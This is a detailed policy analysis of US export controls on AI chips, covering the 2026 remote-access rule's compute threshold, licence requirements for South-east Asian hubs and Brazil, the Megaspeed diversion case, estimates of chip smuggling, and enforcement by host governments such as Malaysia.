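An H100 has a TPP of 15,832. The limit of 12,000,000 therefore allows an operator to provide up to 757 H100s to restricted customers without a licence.

For newer chips, the answer depends on which speed the exporter has to use. A B200 or GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, which would give it a TPP of about 39,600. But TPP uses whichever bit length gives the highest score. Nvidia advertises the GB300 at about 15,000 dense teraFLOPS for 4-bit numbers, which would give it a TPP of about 60,000 (15,000 × 4).

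| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the threshold | Whole servers or racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 94 eight-chip servers |
| B200 | about 39,600 | about 303 | 37 eight-chip servers |
| GB300, by 8-bit speed | about 39,600 | about 303 | 4 racks of 72 |
| GB300, by 4-bit speed | about 60,000 | about 200 | 2 racks of 72 |

The last row probably applies to the GB300, in which case a third rack would put an operator over the limit. Even 303 GB300s need only about 0.8 megawatts of site power. Aolani's planned cluster works out to roughly $69,000 per chip, and at that price 303 Blackwell chips would cost about $21 million, including their servers.

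All the known rentals with published chip counts are far above the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia are nearly eight times the threshold, Tencent's 15,000 B200s in Japan are about fifty times, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is almost 120 times.

BIS says the rule covers computing power at a level that can be used to train or run advanced models. The threshold looks low for training, since Noah Tan, in a 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, considered even INF Tech's 2,300 chips far too few to train a new frontier model. But a few hundred B200s are useful for running a model, and a low threshold makes it harder to divide a large cluster into exempt pieces. Some military work still falls below the threshold, as the Chinese military laboratory that wanted sixteen H100s in 2025 could have rented them with 2 percent of the allowance.

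### Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

Advanced chips now also need a licence if they are going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. This requirement has no minimum quantity and applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. A supplier needs a licence to send even one server of B200s to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur. The requirement also covers transfers within each country, so a Malaysian operator needs a licence to sell used servers to another Malaysian company.

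The exclusion covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in the United States. Microsoft can keep sending chips to its data centers in Johor as long as the exporter reports the shipments. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says the reports are monthly. Unlike the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule, the exclusion doesn't extend to companies from close allies, so a Japanese company that wants to install its own AI chips in Johor faces the same requirement as a Malaysian one.

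American companies are exempt only from the licence based on destination. If Microsoft wanted new chips in Johor so that it could provide Alibaba with more than 12 million TPP, the supplier would still need a licence under § 744.24.

The two requirements work best together, because the end-use control depends on what suppliers and operators know and are willing to admit. In Malaysia, BIS can now examine a non-American purchase and ask about the customers before the chips arrive. Japan is not on the list, so if the Japanese provider that serves Tencent wants more chips, BIS may hear about it only if somebody in the supply chain decides that § 744.24 applies.

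BIS chose the five countries because of what it calls a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence of this risk and doesn't show how much diversion new licences would prevent beyond what better enforcement of the old rules would. The evidence for Malaysia and Singapore is public and fairly strong. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because it is far from China and had fewer than 50,000 H100-equivalents on record in 2025.

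Smugglers can also respond to a list of countries by using countries that are not on it. Konstantin Pilz of the Center for Technology and Statecraft told Rogelberg that smuggling networks would probably have to shift to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. BIS cited this kind of evasion as a reason for applying the AI Diffusion Rule worldwide in 2025. The Secretary of Commerce can add a country to the list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, but smugglers will already have moved there by the time it is added.

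The list affects chip designers too. Factories and packaging companies must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-center chips unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to overcome this presumption when the designer is unapproved and is in a place where AI chips need a licence. Those places now include Singapore and Malaysia. BIS wants to stop companies from restricted countries ordering chips of their own design through a third country. The change may also make it harder for an ordinary start-up in Singapore to get a chip made.

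### The exception for recommendations

A recommender system predicts which video a person will watch next or which product they might buy. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba run these systems on a huge scale for customers in South-east Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted "commercial recommender systems" from the end-use control on the grounds that they don't pose the same threat to national security as advanced AI models.

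The reasoning is sensible, and without the exemption the rule would have affected a lot of ordinary regional business. But the exemption depends on how a chip is used, and a tenant can switch a B200 from ranking videos to training a language model on the same day, without moving any hardware or signing a new contract.

An operator has some ways to check what a tenant is running. Demand for recommendations rises and falls with the number of people using an app, while a large training run keeps thousands of chips busy around the clock for weeks and sends heavy traffic between them. But a company also has to train its recommender, and that training can look much the same from outside. If the tenant owns the servers, the operator may see little more than how much electricity they use. A contract could require the tenant to share usage logs or accept audits. That would make false statements riskier,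 though an operator that depends on one Chinese customer has little incentive to look closely.

### Three operators

A Thai cloud company with 2,000 B200s might rent 200 of them to a robotics company in Shenzhen. Those 200 chips come to 7.9 million TPP, so § 744.24 requires nothing and the rental can continue. If the cloud company also rents 150 chips in a second, linked data center to a company in Shanghai, the total rises to 13.9 million TPP and the cloud company needs a licence. The threshold appears to apply to all restricted customers combined, even if each one is below it. In either case, any new chips for the cloud company need a destination licence because it is a Thai company in Thailand.

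A Malaysian operator that rents 10,000 B200s to a model developer in Hangzhou provides 396 million TPP, 33 times the threshold. If the service began before the rule, the operator must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue it. BIS will review the application case by case and could approve or refuse it. The operator could instead cut the customer back to about 300 chips, or end the contract and look for another tenant.

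The operator could also try to sell the servers, but a transfer to a Malaysian or Singaporean buyer would need a license. A transfer to a US company would only need to be reported, so American cloud companies are the easiest buyers for hardware that Chinese customers leave behind. If several operators try to sell at once, those companies will be able to demand low prices.

Suppose an operator in Singapore rents 5,000 B200s to a Chinese shopping company that says it uses them only for recommendations. The chips exceed the threshold more than 16 times over, but the end-use control doesn't apply if the statement is true. The operator still has to decide whether to believe it. The statement is plausible if the company serves millions of shoppers in the region. If the company has just announced a large language model and wants its chips wired together for training, the operator may be aware of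 a high probability that the statement is false. If the tenant openly moved 1,000 of the chips to a chatbot, those chips would count for 39.6 million TPP and the operator would need a licence for the change of use.

### Deadlines and earlier deployments

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day for qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
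| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing services above the threshold must have a licence |

Operators must have a licence by the February deadline, so one that applies in January is relying on BIS to decide quickly. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so the rule will disrupt some contracts long before they expire.

A data center that continues without a licence will "face future export restrictions". This threatens the operator's access to new chips but doesn't clearly make the existing rental an offence. The legal basis for going further looks weak. If an operator has served the same customer from the same chips since 2025, nobody has exported a chip or changed its use since the rule took effect. But an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips still has good reason to comply.

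BIS also made claims, which Morrison Foerster calls "contestable", about whether earlier deployments for Chinese customers had been legal. It describes the new control as a "logical extension" of one that already required licences for chips exported "for" Chinese-headquartered companies. On a broad reading, "for" could include a cluster that a Malaysian company bought to serve a single Chinese tenant. An operator that needed a licence in 2025 and didn't have one could face penalties now.

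The operators have the stronger argument. BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 support it, and Wiley concludes from those opinions that US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing such access. The May 2026 guidance from BIS, which let bona fide operators keep using installed chips, also supports it. And if the old rules had covered ordinary rentals, BIS would hardly have needed a new one. The argument does not extend to sham arrangements, because an operator that was really controlled from China would have failed the headquarters test all along.

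### A rule written by the Treasury

In its press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) credited the text of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council (the president's foreign policy and security staff), which had also ordered the rule. It is very unusual for BIS not to write its own rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported that the Commerce Department was completing the rule.

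Rhodium Group calls the episode Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's "Commerce coup". It says Bessent and others had pressed the Commerce Department to act against Megaspeed, and the department had delayed an Entity List designation for months. The rule came out during the scandal over Megaspeed's links to Nvidia, days before President Trump left to meet President Xi in Shenzhen.

BIS issued the rule as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment. Johnson notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies, and that the Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act to skip prior notice. Advance notice would have given operators time to stock up on chips, but it might also have clarified what "linked" means before companies had to comply.

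Who wrote the rule could matter more for how BIS applies it than for its content. BIS does not normally consult the Treasury on licence applications, so the Treasury officials who pushed for the control may have little formal say in the case-by-case decisions that determine how strict it is. The rule becomes close to a ban if BIS refuses most applications, but mainly a way to monitor Chinese customers and set conditions if it approves most of them.

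### Splitting up customers

A Chinese developer could try to stay below the threshold by renting a little from each of many data centers. Replacing ByteDance's planned Malaysian cluster this way would take about 119 unlinked sites with 303 B200s each. Replacing the roughly 400,000 Blackwells that Chinese companies appear to rent outside the United States would take more than 1,300 such sites.

This is a serious obstacle to training a large model, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Sites connected closely enough to do that would probably count as linked. But if the developer rents from five different companies and connects the sites itself, each operator may see only its own share and have no reason to suspect the rest.

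Running a finished model is much easier to divide among data centers than training one, because each user's question can go to a different site and the sites don't need to exchange data while processing them. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may move training to China and run their models overseas. The rule also covers running models, but small, separate sites could do much of that work within the threshold.

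Customers can also hide who owns them. Use by companies known to belong to the same group is added together, so a Shanghai group would gain from renting through ten shell companies only if the operator mistook them for separate Singaporean start-ups. A developer could instead move abroad openly, as DayOne did when it separated from GDS. If its headquarters and ultimate parent were really in Singapore, the rule would let it rent as many chips as it liked, even if its founders and most of its engineers were Chinese.

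### Data centers in the United States

Section 744.24 doesn't cover data centers in the United States, so Chinese companies can still rent any number of chips there. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), but closing this gap requires a law such as the Remote Access Security Act.

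Defenders of the rule can point out that American data centers provide only about 13 percent of China's remote access and are easier for US agencies to monitor, but that share may rise. If Chinese companies replaced a tenth of the chips they rent in other countries with chips in the United States, they would add about 40,000 Blackwells to the 60,000 that ByteDance is expected to be renting there. Senators can ask Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about this on 17 December, when he is due to appear before the Banking Committee.

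### The work left to BIS

According to Tan, BIS already struggled to enforce its controls on hardware. The rule gives it several new jobs. It has to review applications for non-American purchases in five countries, read monthly reports on the American ones, and decide on existing services before 17 February. It also has to find operators that should have applied and didn't. Malaysia alone has 117 data centers, and a room that uses less than a megawatt can be over the threshold. Bureaucracy Times adds that the rule doesn't make clear how to measure whether enforcement has succeeded.

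BIS's job is smaller than the number of data centers suggests, because most of the computing power is in large clusters. A site with 36,000 B200s needs tens of megawatts, a specialised supplier and usually a bank loan, so many people know about it. BIS could concentrate on sites of that size and accept that it will miss many small ones. The exclusion for American companies also spares it many licence applications.

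Private companies have done much of the early enforcement. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. At $80,000 per chip, the price in Tencent's Japanese contract, that would be about 157,000 chips, or two fifths of the estimated 400,000 Blackwells that Chinese companies rent outside the United States. The comparison is loose because some of the business was probably for chips not yet installed. Delayed contracts can also resume. Operators and their banks don't yet know how readily BIS will grant licences, or what it will do in late February to a data center that has neither obtained a licence nor cut off its Chinese customers.

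## Diversion of chips through hub countries

Diversion moves chips to a user or place that the export rules or the licence forbid, usually in China, whereas a lawful rental leaves them where the supplier sent them. Either can begin with an order from a cloud company in South-east Asia that has no Chinese parent on paper, so the supplier may not be able to tell them apart when it makes the sale.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, long said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", Quartz reported. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he now believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia's chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). People still disagree about how many chips have reached China, who moved them and who should have noticed.

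### Why diversion is easier to hide in a busy hub

The number of chips arriving in a hub matters most for diversion. CNAS describes one smuggler who reportedly handled a $120 million order of servers with 2,400 H100s for a customer in China. DayOne's Nusajaya campus in Johor added about 300,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten months of 2026, so an order of that size would be less than 1 percent of the campus's growth. CNAS (2023) predicted this problem, reasoning that more restricted chips in the world would mean more opportunities to divert them.

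Many chips also pass through several companies. Nvidia may sell to a server maker, which sells to a distributor, which sells to a cloud company, and each seller may know only the next buyer. *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), by C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, lists opaque vendor networks and resale by non-Chinese third parties among the gaps in the controls. Until November 2026, a sale from one Malaysian company to another generally needed no licence, so BIS usually received no application to review.

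The usual warning signs are also less informative in a boom. A two-year-old company with little public history, unfamiliar investors and a huge first order would stand out in most industries. In Johor, it could be a real cloud company with a large tenant, as Aolani Cloud seems to be. A compliance officer who rejected every such buyer would turn away a lot of lawful business.

Finally, servers can be moved after an inspection. The eight-chip servers that hold most H100s are much lighter than a full rack of 72 Blackwell chips, and neither kind is fixed to the building. Huang used to say that Nvidia's systems weigh "nearly two tons" and are easy to track, which may be true of the full rack.

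### Megaspeed's missing chips

The largest unresolved case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company with sites in Malaysia and Indonesia. It split from the Chinese gaming company 7Road in 2023 and quickly became a very large buyer of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes press reports that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its founding and November 2025. This included at least 136,000 chips, nearly four times the number planned for ByteDance's cluster in Malaysia. Rogelberg more recently valued the chips that Megaspeed is suspected of diverting at $7.5 billion or more. The higher figure probably reflects the size of Megaspeed's purchases, since no public evidence shows that all those chips were diverted.

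The suspicion rests largely on some 50,000 chips that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia did not find when it catalogued the servers and racks across Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the missing chips, mostly B200s, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s.

A gap in an inventory doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips could have been in storage, on their way to a new site, or with another lawful buyer. But if all 50,000 were running outside China, they would need roughly 130 megawatts of site power, based on the figures for Nvidia's GB300. That is about seven times the 18 megawatts that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix rented from DayOne. Data centers of that size are hard to overlook, so Megaspeed should be able to answer much of the question by showing where the chips are.

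The US government began asking questions well before the case became a scandal. In a joint statement with the Commerce Department, the Department of Justice (2026) gave this timeline:

- In 2024, Commerce opened an investigation after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officers inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang.
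- The Justice Department then took over the lead in a criminal investigation.

The statement doesn't include the agents' findings. Commerce later paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said in late November that investigations were continuing.

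CBS News' *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) summarises Nvidia's position as a denial that it knowingly sold advanced chips to companies that diverted them to China. The EAR defines knowledge broadly, so this denial leaves open whether Nvidia had knowledge in the legal sense. Nvidia stopped the sales a month after investigators asked for its records, which suggests that the request did more to end them than the company's own checks. It would help to know when Nvidia counted the 86,000 chips and whether it compared the count with its sales records.

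According to the *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Jensen Huang also had an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang. Due diligence depends on staff who are willing to question a large customer, which is harder if their chief executive has a private tie to it. It is not yet known whether the relationship affected any sale or check.

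The public record on Megaspeed contains claims of very different strength:

| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Megaspeed diverted chips to China | Alleged; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and there were no reported charges as of 24 November |
| About 50,000 of its chips are unaccounted for | Inferred from press figures for imports and Nvidia's count |
| Megaspeed poses a significant risk of diversion | Found by the US agencies that decide on Entity List additions |
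| Smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China | Admitted by Huang in general terms |
| Nvidia knowingly broke export law | Denied by Huang under oath |

Megaspeed says that Alice Huang left in August 2025 and that it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. It also says that verifiable evidence does not support the press reports.

### The Entity List action

BIS filed the Entity List rule on 23 November 2026, and the Federal Register published it two days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send the seven companies anything subject to the EAR, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial. BIS based the listings on a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, so it did not have to prove that any diversion had happened.

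One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba denied that Apex had ever diverted restricted chips and said it would pursue all legal avenues. If Alibaba owns Apex, exporters already needed a licence to sell Apex any AI chips under the headquarters test, so the listing mainly adds a licence requirement for less advanced goods.

The United States blacklisted Megaspeed only in November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to it. The remote access rule had just introduced licences for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Until the listing, a supplier unaware of the investigation would not have found Megaspeed on any official list. *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026) reports that President Trump backed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the delay, saying that Lutnick had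 been careful not to upset China.

The same article describes a dispute over whether the listing works. The listing lacks a footnote, included in earlier listings aimed at AI chip buyers, that extends the ban to foreign-made goods containing US technology, so Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, questioned whether BIS could block chips made in Taiwan. BIS replied that its rules already cover AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right, because the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing applies worldwide. The missing footnote could still matter for other foreign-made equipment that a data center needs.

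### The 2025 estimate

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took 10,000 to several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Those chips would have supplied 1 to 40 percent of the training capacity China acquired that year, or about 10 percent at the median.

CNAS estimated the scale of chip smuggling by multiplying the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year. Both figures came from journalists' interviews with sellers. Six news outlets had independently reported large-scale smuggling, which was good evidence that it existed, but the evidence on its size was thin. A few very large sellers could change the total greatly, and reporters were more likely to meet sellers who wanted customers.

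### The 2026 estimate

Epoch AI's median estimate, published in April 2026, is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate combines two calculations, one based on chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains and the other on chips that appear for sale in China. The two should give similar totals because smugglers have to obtain chips before they can sell them.

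For the first calculation, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news reports. They add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for nearly nine tenths of them:

| Alleged source | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000 | about 141,000 |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000 | about 111,000 |
| All other cases | about 27,000 | about 30,000 |

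Epoch AI then reduced the total because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, assuming that the reports are about 80 percent accurate. It also increased the total because most smuggling probably goes undetected. Its median assumption is that the known cases represent 25 percent of the chips diverted, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud because it had no closer comparison.

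The estimate depends heavily on Megaspeed, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Counting three quarters of the Supermicro chips (the middle of Epoch AI's range), half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the other known cases gives about 190,000 H100-equivalents. Multiplying by 0.8 and dividing by 0.25 gives roughly 610,000, fairly close to Epoch AI's median of 530,000 for this method. The result would be about 430,000 if Megaspeed diverted nothing and about 790,000 if all its missing chips went to China. Each chip counted in the known cases adds more than three to the total, so one unresolved investigation can change the estimate by hundreds of thousands.

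The second calculation follows CNAS's approach. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It allows for bigger sellers between April and July 2025, when the United States had also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of chips in those months, and that one seller handled almost $400 million. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

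| Method | Median | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips leaving supply chains | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Chips on sale in China | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The combined median is closer to the second figure even though Epoch AI gave the first more weight. Both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging random draws from them raises the median.

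ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria reached a lower total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The three estimates are similar but not independent, because Zakaria started from CNAS's figure for 2024 and Epoch AI used CNAS's model for half of its work. If journalists misjudged the number of sellers, all three estimates are off in the same direction.

The estimates agree more closely on chips than on computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the number of smuggled chips rose from 169,000 in 2024 to 280,000 in 2025, while their total computing power tripled because about half of the 2025 chips were Blackwells. ChinaTalk estimates that China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of computing power in total, including remote access. It cites the secrecy of smuggling as one of two main reasons it can't narrow that figure down.

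None of these studies estimates how many chips went through each hub. For Malaysia, the gap of about $3 billion between Chinese and Malaysian customs records for 2024 and 2025 allows a very rough estimate. At the price Megaspeed paid, about $34,000 per chip, $3 billion would buy around 90,000 chips, or a fifth of the roughly 450,000 that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in those years. Some of the gap may be ordinary bookkeeping, and it would not include smuggled servers that nobody declared correctly.

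### End-use checks

In an end-use check, BIS agents visit a buyer to confirm that it has the goods and is using them as it said it would. A check can expose a company that has no data center or has far fewer servers than it bought. But it can't show where the servers will be a month later, and agents can't tell by walking through the data hall whether a customer in Shanghai is using the servers over the internet.

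The $120 million order that CNAS describes was so large that, according to Epoch AI, it triggered a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia, whose staff wanted to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled. Inspectors sent to protect expensive equipment may not ask the questions that an export investigator would, and a single visit cannot show whether the chips are moved later.

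Repeated visits would help, especially unannounced ones. An operator that knows the date of an audit can prepare for it, as Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. But American officials can't simply walk into a Malaysian data center. In Singapore they went with local police, and that kind of cooperation takes time to arrange. BIS also has few people for the work, so it will probably have to choose sites using tips, customs records and suppliers' reports.

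### Due diligence by sellers

Sellers see an order before the chips leave, which gives them a better chance to prevent diversion than an inspector has. They can ask who owns the buyer, who will use the chips, and whether the buyer has enough space and electricity to run them. The last question is particularly useful because a buyer can invent a customer fairly easily, whereas a landlord or a utility can confirm whether the buyer has the roughly 27 megawatts that 10,000 Blackwell chips need.

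US prosecutors allege that employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, helped send $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China. The indictment alleges that this company lacked the capacity to store or use them, so a basic check of its premises should have exposed the scheme. But some of the people at Supermicro who could have raised the alarm were allegedly running it. Prosecutors say that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and the courts have yet to test much of the rest.

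Fortune (2026) describes corporate compliance programmes as an intended cure-all for a growing list of smuggling cases. These programmes work against careless sales, because a company that ignores obvious warning signs can be liable for what it should have known. They work less well when a salesperson earns more by not asking questions, or when the first buyer passes every check and then resells the chips, since the server maker has no contract with later owners and may never learn who they are.

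A duty on resellers would extend the questions further down the supply chain. The new licence requirement in the five listed hubs already does this in part, because an honest reseller there now has to tell BIS who the next owner is. Dishonest resellers won't apply for a licence, but their customers will have trouble showing that they own the chips lawfully, which should make it harder for them to get repairs or a bank loan.

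### Chip location verification

Being able to verify a chip's location would reduce the need to trust its owner. In the most direct method, a trusted computer at a known place sends a signal, or ping, to the chip. The chip returns a code only it can produce, and the computer measures the delay.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time a chip takes to reply to a computer limits how far away it can be. If a chip replies to a computer in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 2.5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 500 kilometres. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, because network congestion can also delay replies from nearby chips.

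Location checks could confirm remotely and often that tens of thousands of chips are still roughly where they should be. A chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be broken, in storage or disconnected. Inspectors would at least know where to look first, and a company would find it hard to attribute 50,000 unresponsive chips to faults. Like inspections, however, location checks don't reveal who is using a chip, so a B200 in Johor would pass even while training a model for a company in Hangzhou.

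The Chip Security Act was introduced in May 2025. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require "chip security mechanisms" on covered chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The bill defines these mechanisms broadly enough to include periodic audits at the approved site as well as pings that check a chip's location. Commerce would choose which to require, so the Act could become law without any chip having to report its location.

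In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible. Foster said they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account.

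By 8 December the House had included the Chip Security Act in its annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales of chips and chip-making machines. None of the three was law yet, but AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

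If the Act became law in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. If the world's computing power keeps growing 2.6 times a year, chips sold before the deadline would still provide almost 40 percent of it a year later, assuming nobody had retired any of them. The requirement would apply to these older chips only at their next lawful transfer or border crossing.

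### Does pressure on one hub move the trade?

Smuggling networks can cross borders more easily than the agencies that pursue them. The seven companies on the Entity List are in three countries. Pilz expects the smugglers to go next to Japan, Taiwan and Europe, which all have large legitimate markets for AI servers. Taiwanese companies also assemble many of the servers.

A network that moves, however, needs new front companies, suppliers willing to sell to them, and a believable reason for each purchase. Epoch AI thinks the recent disruption of several large operations may have reduced the flow, and the Justice Department has charged seventeen people in six other investigations since Trump returned to office. If a handful of large schemes moved most of the chips, breaking one up could reduce the total for some time, but the effect would be smaller if the trade consisted of hundreds of small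 sellers.

Demand for smuggled chips may be rising at the same time. When the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, Chinese buyers turned to smuggled chips. The remote access rule could push companies that had been renting Blackwells lawfully to do the same. Smugglers could probably replace only part of what those companies lose, since the foreign rentals seem to provide more computing power than Epoch AI's median estimate for two years of smuggling.

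Customs records may not show whether smuggling has moved to another hub, because China records Taiwanese-made servers as imports from Taiwan, whatever route they take. Prices in the Chinese grey market could be more useful. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If that premium stays the same while South-east Asian routes close, smugglers have probably found other routes at little extra cost. A higher premium would be harder to interpret, because it could mean either that enforcement is working or that former renters have started to bid for the same chips.

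## How host governments enforce and resist the controls

The US government decides who may buy more AI chips, but once the chips have arrived, it needs the host government's help to find out where they are and who is using them. A BIS agent who suspects that servers have left a data center in Johor must rely on Malaysian officials to search the building, summon its staff or stop a lorry on the way to the port. Malaysia and Singapore have given some of this help, though both insist that they are applying their own laws, not American ones.

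### What a host can do that Washington cannot

*Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that Malaysian officials make verification visits to data centers, including those where Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix is a tenant. The trade ministry, MITI, is also checking with customs whether anyone has re-exported imported chips. Customs officers can hold a container while they compare declarations, whereas a US investigator has to ask for the same records.

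Host officials also have better information about local companies than BIS does. When BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List in November 2026, it listed three of them under Malaysia. MITI replied that only Speedmatrix and MSFusion are Malaysian. Tan Ai Leng reports that the third, PT Megaspeed International, is an Indonesian company that neither runs nor rents a data center in Malaysia. The seven companies are therefore in four countries, not the three BIS named.

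Police can treat a lie about where servers are going as fraud, as Singapore has done. State governments and utilities can refuse a site water or electricity. Johor has already rejected projects over their resource use, and in principle it could also reject those whose developers won't identify their tenants.

Malaysia does not yet use all of these powers. Its regulations don't require data centers to disclose their end users, Teoh reports, so an official can inspect a data hall without learning who is renting it. On 12 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government was considering a law to monitor data centers. Developers would have to disclose the operator, the location and the number of GPUs they bring in, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Such a register would make missing chips easier to notice, but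 it would do little about remote use unless it also listed customers.

### Why the interests differ

Washington wants to slow China's AI development. Malaysia gains nothing directly from that and could lose a lot of business. Data centers and cloud computing made up 35.2 percent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021, Mustaffa reports.

People in the industry told Teoh that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data center capacity serves the Chinese market. If that half ran only Nvidia GB300s, it would provide the computing power of about 650,000 H100s, roughly two thirds of what Chinese companies appear to rent outside the United States. The real figure must be lower because some of the capacity runs shopping and social media services on ordinary processors. But even a much lower figure would make Malaysia the most important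 host for Chinese renters.

Nvidia limited its cloud partners' Chinese business before the US government did. It requires them to collect some information about their customers and to keep Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. Under that cap, a partner with 2,000 B200s could have rented 980 of them to Chinese customers, about three times as many as the November rule now lets it provide without a US licence.

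Malaysia also has a strong reason to cooperate. By November 2026 only 55 of its 117 approved data centers were operating, and most of the other 62 presumably still need chips or other equipment. They could have trouble getting it if exporters came to see the country as a bad risk.

In June 2025 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said China opposed "coercing other countries to restrict their cooperation with China", according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). China accounted for about RM38 billion of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Malaysian ministers therefore have good reason to present each new measure as a matter of Malaysian law and good order.

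### Malaysia's permit

The June 2025 statement from Beijing followed a Wall Street Journal report about Chinese engineers who had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data. They planned to train AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers and take the models home. MITI said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. It also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers were "free to make their own commercial decisions". It offered to help any government that wanted to monitor trade in goods covered by that government's export controls.

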